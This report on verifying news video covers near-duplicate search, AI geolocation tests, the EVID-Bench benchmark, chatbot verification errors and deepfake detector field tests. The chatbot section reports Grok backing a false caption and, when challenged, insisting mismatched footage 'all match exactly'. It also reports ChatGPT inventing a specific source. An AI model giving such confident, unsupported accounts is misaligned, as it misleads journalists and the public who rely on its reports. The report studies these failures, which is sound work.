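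Newsrooms still duplicate some work. The EBU notes that in the first days of the Iran war, French, Spanish, British and Belgian members of the Eurovision network all published their own collections of false material. Part of that work was necessary because their audiences read different languages. Sharing is also risky because, if every member adopts one team's answer, a mistake can look like agreement among several newsrooms.

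#### Volunteers

Volunteers add hours that newsrooms don't have to pay for. For example, the BBC wanted to know who had killed women and children in a video that people said came from Cameroon. Cameroon's government had dismissed the video as fake news, claiming that the soldiers had the wrong clothing and weapons. On Twitter, the BBC asked for help from a man named Strick, who did digital investigations in his free time. He told Poynter that a community on the platform verified and debunked media as a hobby.

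Volunteers choose what to work on, so a war that interests them may get hundreds of geolocations while a flood elsewhere gets none. They also don't have to meet deadlines. Some people who appear to be helping are not trying to get the right answer. Ganguly told the Reuters Institute that government-aligned actors knowingly misuse open-source methods to support a political story. A newsroom therefore has to check a volunteer's work before using it, although confirming a proposed street is usually much quicker than searching a whole city.

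### Who pays for the checking?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been one of the largest funders of fact-checking. It launched its programme in 2016, and nearly 160 projects took part in early 2025, about a third of all active fact-checking projects, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to each other's posts. The programme continued in other countries.

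The International Fact-Checking Network recorded a sharp change in funding and staffing during that year.

| Organisations surveyed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

Platforms were one cause, and another was the closure of the US government's aid agency, USAID, which reduced spending on media in many countries. Fact-checkers also lost income from donations and advertising. At the end of the year, 76 percent of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

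Most fact-checking projects have survived so far. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, about 6 percent below the 2024 peak of 464. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped, including Ireland-based Logically Facts, which closed after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok.

Counting projects understates the loss of capacity, because a team that shrinks from ten people to six still counts as one project, even though its *N* in the backlog model falls by 40 percent. But fact-checkers spend much of their time on written claims, so these figures don't show how many hours of video checking have been lost.

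#### Community Notes in place of fact-checkers

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Other users can't see the notes during the test. The test excludes Brazil, where stricter regulation meant that Meta would not necessarily make the same decision, according to Ivan Paganotti, a journalism researcher at the University of São Paulo. *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (Reta, 2026) reports that 14 organisations in Latin America belong to Meta's fact-checking programme.

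Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The story came from AFP, which belongs to the fact-checking programme and so has an interest in its survival.

Meta defends Community Notes partly on scale, saying that on a given day it labels twice as many US posts with notes as it did under its fact-checking programme. But *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 had a note. The figure for X, which has run its system for longer, was 20.5 percent.

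Both findings can be true, because users may be writing many notes about other claims. The 3 percent figure suggests that Meta's US users are not doing the same work as the fact-checkers they replaced. But it comes from one bureau's choice of posts and covers more than video, so it doesn't show how often notes correct false footage.

Notes work well against repeated falsehoods, because a user who recognises an old clip can link to an existing fact-check in a minute or two. The Oversight Board pointed out that notes often rely on fact-checking in this way. If nobody has investigated a clip, the person writing the note would have to work out where and when it was filmed without that help.

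## Can software find where a video really came from?

Software can often trace a misattributed or re-edited video to its source if an earlier copy is online somewhere it can search. Without such a copy, it can only suggest a place or judge the video from its comments and uploader, and both methods are much less reliable. General chatbots have given confident but wrong answers about real footage in the first hours of a crisis.

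### How software recognises a copy

A hash can't find altered copies of a video, because a platform changes the hash whenever it compresses the file. Near-duplicate search compares the pictures instead, in four steps:

1. Choose keyframes. The software detects cuts and takes a still or two from each shot, or it takes one still every second.
2. Turn each keyframe into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A neural network produces the list, and its developers have trained it so that pictures that look alike get similar lists.
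3. Compare the vectors with those of stored videos.
4. Align the matching frames in time, to check that they come in the same order.

A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom corrects for the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

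Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a keyframe from a new clip of a fire has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and two stored frames have (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the first stored frame scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.36. The first may well be a copy with small changes, such as a new logo.

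One matching frame is weak evidence, since two burning warehouses can look alike. But if the frames at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds match stored frames at 41, 42, 43 and 44 seconds, the new clip is almost certainly an extract from the stored video, because chance resemblances would not keep the same 41-second gap.

Alignment can also expose re-edited video. Suppose a bystander films ten seconds of protesters throwing bottles and then ten seconds of police charging, and somebody swaps the two shots.

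| Part of the new clip | Matching part of the original | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 seconds (police charge) | 10–20 seconds | +10 seconds |
| 10–20 seconds (bottles) | 0–10 seconds | −10 seconds |

The gap changes sign at the cut, which reveals the swap. If someone had removed 15 seconds from the middle of a video, the gap would jump by 15 seconds. A person still has to decide whether the edit is misleading, because newsrooms also cut and reorder footage for honest reasons.

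### When the search fails

Compression and small logos usually change the vectors only slightly, but larger edits change them more. Mirroring a clip reverses the picture, so the software may have to search for a flipped version as well. A tight crop removes much of the original picture, while a wide border or a commentator's face in the corner adds things that weren't in it.

Speeding up a clip leaves each frame intact but changes the timing. At double speed, frames one second apart match frames two seconds apart in the stored video, so software that expects the same spacing in both videos will miss the copy. Hoaxers can also combine several edits, as they did with the footage of the bombing at Domodedovo airport.

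Whoever runs the search must also choose the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but returns more videos of other fires.

Software can't find an original that isn't in its index, the stored collection it searches, whatever threshold is used. Newly filmed or generated footage has no earlier copy, and an old clip may survive only in a private messaging group. An organisation can search its own collection frame by frame, but that collection will be tiny compared with the web. The big search engines cover far more, but they mostly match single pictures.

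Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, measured how much a web image search misses. They took 222 manipulated videos made from YouTube footage, submitted 16 frames from each to Google Lens, Google's picture search, and kept the top ten results for every frame. Even with up to 160 links per video, they found an original for only 26 percent of the videos. Google Lens can match a video's thumbnail or cover picture, but search engines don't reliably index the frames inside a video.

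Searching with words worked better. When AI models wrote text queries based on the frames, the most successful, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found an original for 60 percent of the videos after examining at most six candidates for each. The comparison favours text because the models searched only YouTube, where the originals were. Still, investigators have good reason to try describing the event in words when a picture search finds nothing. Toler found the 2012 Russian military exercise by searching with words.

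### The Fake Video Corpus

Papadopoulou, Zampoglou and Papadopoulos (2018), in *A corpus of debunked and verified user-generated videos*, combined both kinds of search to build the Fake Video Corpus, which contains 200 debunked videos, 180 verified videos and 5,195 near-duplicates of them. They reduced each title to a short description of the event, such as "Manila casino attack", translated it into four languages, and searched YouTube, Facebook and Twitter for all the versions. Software that detects near-duplicates then discarded unrelated results, and people removed the remaining mistakes.

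Of the 3,262 copies of debunked videos, 2,716 repeated the false claim and only 87 tried to debunk it. Debunked videos were also reposted over a longer period. On YouTube, the median copy of a verified video appeared one day after the first upload, compared with 62 days for a debunked video. On Facebook, the median was three days for verified videos and 148 days for debunked ones. Fact-checkers have therefore often had time to investigate a false video before somebody reposts it, so a stored collection of debunked videos can be useful.

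### The InVID-WeVerify plugin

The corpus came out of InVID, an EU-funded project that built verification tools for journalists. InVID (2018) offered a free browser plugin and a fuller application. The application could also search the project's own collection for near-duplicates of all or part of a video. By the end of the project, the tools could also detect logos and locations and perform forensic analysis, according to InVID's *Final verification framework* (2019). A later EU project, WeVerify, developed the plugin further, so it is now called InVID-WeVerify.

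One component of both tools collected the information around a video on a single page. Papadopoulou, Zampoglou and colleagues, in *Verification of web videos through analysis of their online context*, explain how it worked. The user pasted in the address of a video on YouTube, Facebook or Twitter and got a report with:

- details of the video and, where the platform supplied them, the uploader
- comments containing words such as "fake" or "where", in seven languages
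- links for searching Google and Yandex with the video's thumbnails
- the weather at the stated place and time, if the user entered them
- any match in the Fake Video Corpus

Comments were sometimes the most useful part. On a video that appeared to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl from gunfire, one viewer correctly commented that the Norwegian filmmaker Lars Klevberg had shot it in Malta. A search for older footage of a real event could not have exposed this video, because Klevberg had staged the scene.

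The earliest copy in the corpus was not always the earliest copy online, so a user who submitted the original video might get a match with a later, false copy. A user in a hurry could then reject genuine footage.

More than 12,000 people used the service over 15 months to check more than 17,000 videos. But it relied on data that other companies controlled. During the project, Facebook restricted access to its data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the service lost many clues about the pages that had posted videos. Apple has since closed Dark Sky, which supplied the service's weather reports.

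### Judging a video by its comments and uploader

The report did not give a verdict, although the researchers had experimented with software that would. They trained two classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort items into groups. One used features of the comments, such as their length, slang and question marks. The other used the wording of the video's description and facts about the uploader, such as the number of subscribers, and neither examined the pictures.

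The table shows the results for first uploads on YouTube, of which 189 were false and 158 genuine. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are false, and recall is the share of false videos that the classifier flags. For comparison, the last row shows what a program would score if it flagged every video.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 91% | 53% |
| Uploader and description | 87% | 59% |
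| Both, with a second pass where they disagreed | 58% | 93% |
| Flagging every video | 54% | 100% |

The comment classifier wrongly flagged few genuine videos, but it missed almost half of the false ones. The combined version caught nearly all the false videos, but it flagged so many genuine ones that it was hardly better than flagging everything.

The corpus labels staged, altered and misattributed videos all as fake, so the scores don't show which kind the classifiers caught. Comments also arrive late. On the genuine YouTube videos, they grew fastest between 12 hours and ten days after upload, and a news desk usually has to decide sooner. A current language model could analyze the meaning of comments instead of counting their question marks, but there would be no comments to analyze in the first few minutes.

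### Can AI models work out the place?

AI models that accept pictures can suggest where a picture was taken even if nobody has posted it before. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests of this ability with 25 of its staff's holiday photos, taken on every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens beat most of the other models.

Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with 24 models, as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports. Bellingcat dropped five photos it had already published, because the models might have had access to the answers. It scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark.

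This time Google's AI Mode came first. It was the only model to identify the Dutch town of Noordwijk from a picture of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many earlier models had placed the picture in Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, and two versions of GPT-5 placed it in France. GPT-5 did considerably worse overall than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. A newsroom that relies on one company's model can therefore get worse results after an update.

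Models have also competed with experts at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View picture. Casapu, the reigning world champion, first uses roads and electricity poles to identify the country, then looks at vegetation and architecture. According to Georgia Tech, AI models come close to the best players but explain their answers poorly. That is a serious weakness in verification, because an explanation that points to a particular roof, for example, lets anyone check the guess by looking for that roof in a satellite image.

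A good guess in such a test may also be too vague for a newsroom. Bellingcat gave full marks for naming the right neighbourhood, but a verifier may need to know which of two buildings there is on fire.

Models had more trouble with news photographs when asked for more than the location. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 percent, were right about all three. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, because news outlets had published all the pictures widely.

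The chatbots did badly partly because most of them described the picture in words and then searched for the description, which can fit many pictures. One model mistook a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one damaged by shelling in Kharkiv, Ukraine, because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok mistook a flood in Valencia, Spain, for one in Venice because somebody in the picture wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

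Chatbots can also be good at reading details. Most of them read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, uses models to pick out details he might miss. The investigator can then confirm or reject the suggested place by checking it against a map.

Both tests used only models from 2025, and the companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would be right.

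### EVID-Bench

Yu and colleagues made their 222 videos for EVID-Bench, a more recent and more demanding test. A model must find related footage and explain what is false about a video. Nine professional editors made 150 of the videos by cutting and combining real footage. The other 72 contain AI-made changes, such as a swapped face.

All nine models used the same search system:

1. The model looks at 64 frames, without sound, and writes a search query.
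2. The system fetches one video from YouTube.
3. If the video seems relevant, the model compares it with the suspect clip and lists what is false.
4. The model decides whether the explanation is complete. If not, it writes another query, for up to six rounds.

Each video has three to five false points. A model gets credit for each point it finds, but a video counts as fully explained only if the model finds them all. GPT-5.5 found 61.43 percent of the points and fully explained 43.24 percent of the videos, the best result on both measures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fully explained 38.74 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 36.90 percent. The lowest score was 26.13 percent.

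The averages hide large differences between kinds of manipulation.

| What somebody did to the footage | Videos | Fully explained by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Added other footage to exaggerate or play down an event | 23 | 87% |
| Put real footage in a false context | 25 | 84% |
| Left out important parts | 25 | 60% |
| Rearranged shots for emotional effect | 25 | 52% |
| Joined unrelated clips into one story | 27 | 52% |
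| Changed the order to reverse cause and effect | 25 | 36% |
| Inserted an AI-generated segment | 24 | 8% |
| Swapped a face | 24 | 4% |
| Added, removed or replaced an object | 24 | 4% |

The 84 percent figure for false context is the closest to a success rate for misattributed video, but it is probably too high for news. The editors chose source videos that a search could find, and they created the false context by joining clips. A newsroom more often receives one uncut clip with a false caption, and the original may be on Telegram or no longer online.

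Success seems to depend heavily on finding the right video for comparison. For videos with important parts left out, GPT-5.5 found 73 percent of the points, with about four points per video. If it had found each point independently, it would have fully explained about 0.73⁴, or 28 percent, of these videos. It fully explained 60 percent, so it tended to get either everything right or a lot wrong. The researchers also found that most of GPT-5.5's successes came from retrieving the original video or part of it.

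But a correct explanation doesn't prove that the model found the original. Qwen3-VL, a Chinese model, found an original for only 23 percent of the videos but fully explained 33 percent. Some of the difference may come from other footage of the same events, which the benchmark accepts as evidence. The AI judges were also given only the text of the answers, so a lucky guess would have counted too. A newsroom would therefore need to see the matching footage.

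#### Why the score for AI-made changes is so low

The researchers kept a video with AI-made changes only if both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to see the manipulation without searching. If the models could have spotted half of all such videos by eye, the benchmark would contain only the other half, and a score of 4 to 8 percent would greatly understate how well the models do on AI-made changes in general.

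The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores. Claude Opus 4.6 played no part in choosing the videos, yet it fully explained only 4 percent of each of the three AI-made kinds. Models often detected an extra segment in a clip but misidentified it as footage from another real video. The edited videos went through a different filter, which kept only those whose false story the two models accepted when they saw the video alone, so those videos were also harder than average.

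The filter removed only the AI-made changes that two models from early 2026 could detect, so later models may do better on the rest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future models may recognise some of them without searching.

#### How people and models compare

Three computer science researchers with video-editing experience tried to explain 54 of the videos and could also search the web. They fully explained 20, or 37.04 percent. With so few videos, the gap between this and GPT-5.5's 43.24 percent could easily be chance, but the people and the model had different strengths.

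| Kind of manipulation | People (54 videos) | GPT-5.5 (222 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made changes | 44% | 6% |
| Editing of one source | 39% | 49% |
| Combining several sources | 28% | 73% |

A person and a model working together might therefore explain more videos than either alone, although the researchers did not test this. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the filter had removed AI-made changes that models could see. The three people were not professional verifiers, who might have done better.

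The researchers also ran three models on 60 authentic videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported manipulation in 16.7 percent of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did so in 5 percent. Most of these mistakes involved product reviews and scenes from daily life, perhaps because the models mistook ordinary cuts for tampering. On the ten videos of accidents, disasters and other live scenes, Gemini was wrong about two and the Claude models about none. There is no such figure for GPT-5.5, so its lead in explaining false videos doesn't show that it is the safest choice for a newsroom.

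#### Why more searching can make the answer worse

Accuracy peaked at six rounds of searching. In one test, somebody had used AI to replace the faces of three instructors in a first-aid video. With six rounds, the model found the original and identified all three swaps. With eight rounds, it also found a Canadian Red Cross tutorial on the same subject, compared the clip with it, concluded that the branding was fake, and then identified only one of the swaps.

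Higher video resolution could also make a model's analysis worse. In one example, an editor had turned footage of a successful sofa restoration into a review claiming that a cleaner had ruined the sofa. At a resolution of 480 lines, the model identified the whole deception. At 720 lines, it listed the added subtitles and reordered shots but missed most of the false story.

### Chatbots as verifiers

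The EVID-Bench system has to search for other footage before it answers. A person who asks a chatbot whether a video is real usually can't tell whether the chatbot has searched for any.

On 8 March 2026 an account on X posted a video of a burning building near Glasgow Central Station and said it showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. When users asked Grok about the video, its replies supported the false caption, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Grok's replies to questions about a genuine photograph of the same fire repeatedly described it as AI-generated. Full Fact matched the video to a clip that the BBC had also used, and geolocated the photograph to a street near the station. RTÉ notes that X's own moderation system showed some users a note saying the fire was not in Tel Aviv.

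A false caption may mislead a model. Cui, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception, Understanding and Reasoning*, found that models tend to give text added to a video as much weight as the footage. They tested on-screen text rather than the wording of a post, so their result doesn't explain Grok's mistake, but a similar weakness could have contributed to it.

Grok gave three different answers about a genuine video from the Minab school within about a day. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) reports that Grok told some users the video showed the 2014 school attack in Peshawar and others that it showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. It also told some users, correctly, that the footage was new and came from Minab. When somebody asked for proof of the Peshawar claim, Grok linked to an NBC News report with footage that looked nothing like the video. After a user pointed this out, Grok replied that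 the crowds, smoke and a silver car "all match exactly".

According to the EBU, Grok kept describing a genuine picture of the destroyed school as old and called the news reports a hoax, while accepting claims from accounts that offered no evidence. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok also said a picture of graves for the Minab victims was taken in Jakarta, Indonesia.

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of calling fake footage real. In June 2025, researchers at DFRLab, which investigates online disinformation, found that Grok had described two AI-generated videos of the Israel-Iran war as real. One appeared to show damage at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion airport. Euronews (2025) reported that Grok attributed this video first to a Houthi missile strike on that airport and then, within minutes, to damage at an airport in Tehran.

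A failed search can also lead a chatbot to label a real picture as fake. In the Tow Center's test, every model classified at least one genuine photograph as AI-generated. GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as fake partly because its search had found no copy in the news, although news outlets had published it.

#### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026 Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was checking, shortly before it published each article. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Its list includes 33 errors from before publication, 17 of them about video. In five of the 17, a chatbot said AI-generated footage was real. Most of the rest involved a wrong place, date or event. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the list doesn't give an error rate.

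The Glasgow video is also in this list. ChatGPT said that it matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 posted in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Such details make an answer look researched, and someone who doesn't look for the N12 video could easily believe it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified footage of the 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A journalist who believed this would have had no reason to look for the original. The model made the same mistake again after Full Fact had published its article. In several other cases, chatbots that were wrong at first gave the right answer once an article was online, often citing it, so some of their success depends on a person having already checked the footage.

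OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection for developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the videos. The second objection matters for video, because a model that can't open the file has little to compare. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when many of the fact-checks were already online for Gemini to find.

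## Can software tell that a video was generated or altered?

Software can sometimes detect generated or altered video. Detectors do well on fakes that resemble their training data, but much worse on clips from new generators or clips that a platform has compressed. Openly available detectors have done little better than guessing on the output of 2026 video generators. Commercial detectors have done better in some field tests but have also missed many fakes. A high score is useful evidence of fakery alongside other checks, but a low score is very weak evidence that a video is authentic.

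### How a detector works

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers collect genuine and fake clips, label them, and train a neural network until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Nobody tells the network what to look for, so it learns whatever differences best separate the two groups.

The traces depend on how somebody made the fake. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* describes several places to look.

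| Where the software looks | What a fake may leave there |
|---|---|
| Pixels in one frame | A warped or badly blended edge where a new face covers the old one |
| Frequencies (how quickly brightness changes across the picture) | A faint regular pattern from the way a generator builds up its pictures |
| Motion between frames | Lighting, face shape or background that shifts slightly |
| Faces | Unnatural blinking or eye movement |
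| Sound and lips | Mouth movements that don't fit the words |

Many of these traces are no help with news footage, because an AI-generated clip of a burning bridge, for example, may contain no faces or speech.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a commercial detector made by their own company, BitMind. It works roughly as follows:

1. The software takes about 16 frames from the video, shrinks them and sorts them into groups.
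2. Four neural networks examine each frame.
3. Further components compare the frames in a group, to pick up faults in motion.
4. For each group, the software produces one number for "real" and one for "fake", and converts them into a score.
5. It combines the groups' scores, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

If the 16 frames are spread evenly over a minute of video, they are about four seconds apart, so a one-second alteration could fall between them. BitMind has a slower mode that covers the whole clip, but Miyachi and Uys did not use it in their tests.

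Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* that faults in single frames were much more useful to their detector than inconsistencies over time. Motion may therefore matter less for detecting deepfakes than one would expect.

### Choosing a threshold

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. Suppose a detector gives five fakes scores of 98, 91, 74, 45 and 20 percent, and five genuine clips scores of 82, 48, 30, 12 and 5 percent.

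| Flag clips that score at least | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A lower threshold for flagging videos catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. A newsroom that misses a fake may broadcast it, while one that believes a false alarm may throw away the only footage of a real event.

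Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip. The ten clips above make 25 pairs of one fake and one genuine clip, and the fake scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is 19 ÷ 25, or 0.76. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

A detector can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people need. Miyachi and Uys ran BitMind's detector on 814 clips that had circulated in 2024, and its AUC was 0.82. At a threshold of 50 percent, it caught 224 of the 385 fakes (58 percent) and wrongly flagged 59 of the 429 genuine clips (14 percent). At a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 percent of genuine clips, it caught 24 percent of the fakes.

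### What field tests have found

#### Videos that circulated in 2024

Those 814 clips come from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a collection of media that people had flagged as possibly AI-made, including 45 hours of video. Much of it came through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists and fact-checkers used.

The researchers tested three open detectors, whose code anyone can download. Their AUCs were between 0.87 and 0.96 on the test sets in their original papers, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on the 2024 videos. The best of six commercial video detectors had an AUC of 0.79 and judged 78 percent of the videos correctly. The researchers estimate that trained human analysts would get at least 90 percent right.

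This test is now mostly of historical interest because it predates generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2. It also left out videos without realistic human faces, such as a generated clip of a burning tower with nobody in sight.

#### Political videos

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 173 political videos posted on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Fact-checkers or news outlets had already established whether each one was real. The published percentages imply that 141 were fake and 32 genuine, and they can also be used to calculate how many genuine videos two of the three commercial tools flagged.

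| Commercial detector, September 2025 | Fakes missed | Genuine videos flagged | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 11% | Not known | 77% | 0.45 |
| AI or Not | 17% | 19 of 32 | 75% | 0.59 |
| Hive | 66% | 3 of 32 | 45% | 0.78 |
| Flagging every video | 0% | 32 of 32 | 82% | 0.50 |

All three tools were less accurate than labeling every video fake, partly because fakes made up four-fifths of the collection, so that approach would be right four-fifths of the time. It would be useless in a newsroom because it would reject every genuine clip.

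The paper's figures show that Hive tended to mistake fake videos for real ones, although its text says the opposite. Of the 51 videos Hive flagged, 48 were fake, but so were 93 of the 122 it cleared. In this collection, a high Hive score was therefore good evidence that a video was fake, but a low score was almost no evidence that it was real. Hive also had the highest AUC of the three, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes.

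Users can't easily find that better threshold themselves. Lin and colleagues point out that users would need a set of videos they already knew to be real or fake, and that the best threshold changes as new kinds of fake appear.

Open detectors did slightly worse than Hive at separating the two groups. The best of 12 detectors from academic researchers had an AUC of 0.74 on the videos, and the best of three from a US government research programme had an AUC of 0.66.

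#### Crisis footage from current generators

The test most relevant to news also had the most discouraging results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave video generators the first frame and a written description of each of 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. The generators then continued the scene. A hoaxer could do the same with a news photograph.

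Nine generators, including Kling, Runway and Seedance 2.0, produced 16,056 fakes. The researchers removed the sound and encoded every clip in the same format so that detectors could not rely on differences in sound or format.

Seven open detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 in earlier tests. On the crisis clips, their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator. With thresholds that flagged 5 percent of the genuine clips, they caught an average of only 3 to 8 percent of each generator's fakes. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught 5 percent.

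The best detector also changed with the generator. ForgeLens and DeCoF each came first on four generators, and ReStraV came first on Kling. A journalist who doesn't know which program made a clip therefore can't know which of these detectors to rely on.

*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found similar swings in two general-purpose video classifiers. Their average AUCs across 11 generators were 0.52 and 0.56, and one scored 0.72 on clips from Pika but 0.29 on clips from CausVid.

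Liang and colleagues did not test commercial detectors, so their results don't show how Hive or BitMind would do on the same clips. The test is also unusually hard, because each fake begins with a frame from the genuine clip and so matches its scene.

#### General AI models

Liang and colleagues also tested ten general AI models on the clips. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was accurate about 63 percent of the time when real and fake clips were weighted equally. Its accuracy ranged from 54 percent on Seedance 2.0 to 75 percent on LTX, an open generator.

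Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), writing for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested three chatbots on Sora videos without watermarks. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent.

The chatbot GPT-5 did much better on the political videos, with an AUC of 0.85, higher than any commercial detector's. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from searching the web, where they could have found published fact-checks of these videos.

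### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

#### New generators and misleading clues

Richings and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London built a detector with an AUC above 0.998 (1 is a perfect score) on current fakes. When they tested it on fakes made with techniques from six months later, the share of fakes it caught fell by more than 30 percent.

The training set for a detector may also lack the fakes most likely to fool a newsroom. *CoCoVideo* (2026) points out that one recent set, BusterX, has more than 200,000 clips but only about 1,000 from commercial generators. Most of the rest come from open generators, whose clips people can often recognise by eye.

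Some detectors learn clues that have little to do with the picture. In *RobustSora* (2025), ten models became 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on AI-generated clips after the researchers erased the watermarks. The detector Skyra apparently relied on the time of each frame, which it receives along with the picture. Liang and colleagues tested two versions of Skyra on 633 fakes that had fooled five human reviewers, together with the matching genuine clips. The versions got 72 and 75 percent right, but both fell to 54 percent when the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers.

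Fakes based on a real picture are harder for some detectors to catch. Liang and colleagues tested detectors built on multimodal AI models against fakes from a single generator. On average, the detectors caught 71 percent of fakes made from text alone, 43 percent of those made from text and a genuine first frame, and 28 percent of those made from text and genuine first and last frames.

#### Compression and reposting

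A video can lose the fine traces that detectors rely on when platforms compress it or people alter and repost it. Liang and colleagues simulated both on 150 genuine clips and the matching fakes. The table shows the average results for the same multimodal detectors.

| Changes to the clips | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Re-encoding | 30% |
| Re-encoding and a news-style badge | 14% |
| Re-encoding and half the resolution | 8% |
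| All of these and a lower frame rate | 1% |

The badge made the detectors more likely to label both real and fake clips as real, even though it didn't change the event in the clip. A hoaxer could get the same effect by adding a fake news logo.

By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that extra blurring and compression made little difference to most detectors. The political videos had already circulated on social media, which had probably done much of the damage before the test. This is another reason a score for the uploader's original file is more useful than one for a scraped copy.

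Short and dark clips cause similar trouble, because a short clip has few frames and darkness hides detail. Some detectors reject certain videos without giving an answer. Chandra and colleagues had to leave out results where a tool rejected a file for its length or because too few frames contained a face. Incode rejected some of the political videos because it found no face or only a very small one.

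#### Partial edits

Software can miss a fake when part of the video is genuine. In the 2024 collection, the open detectors' accuracy was 31 percent lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17 percent lower on videos with alterations outside the face, such as a changed object or location.

Miyachi and Uys show how this happens with still pictures. They tested their detector on pictures altered by four programs that fill in part of an image. It almost always gave the altered pictures higher scores than genuine ones, with AUCs of about 0.98 to 0.99. But a small fake area raises the overall score only a little, so at the usual threshold of 50 percent, the detector caught only 41 to 53 percent of the altered pictures.

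#### Languages and sound

Software can detect a fake voice in a video even when it finds no signs of fakery in the picture. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* reports that the tools the newspaper tested were better at detecting fake audio than fake pictures and video.

Audio detectors are also less accurate on some clips. After Chandra and colleagues retrained their detectors on the 2024 collection, accuracy was still about 7 percent lower for languages other than English and 18 percent lower for clips with background music. The detectors missed many more fakes when there was music, which anyone can add to a video in seconds.

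### Do retraining and combining detectors help?

Developers argue that a detector goes out of date only if they stop updating it. BitMind, for example, draws on a continuous competition in which some participants earn rewards for producing AI-generated media that current detectors miss, and others submit better detectors. BitMind builds its product from the winning entries and the new training data.

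Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of the video detector on one set of clips, which included output from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.936 |

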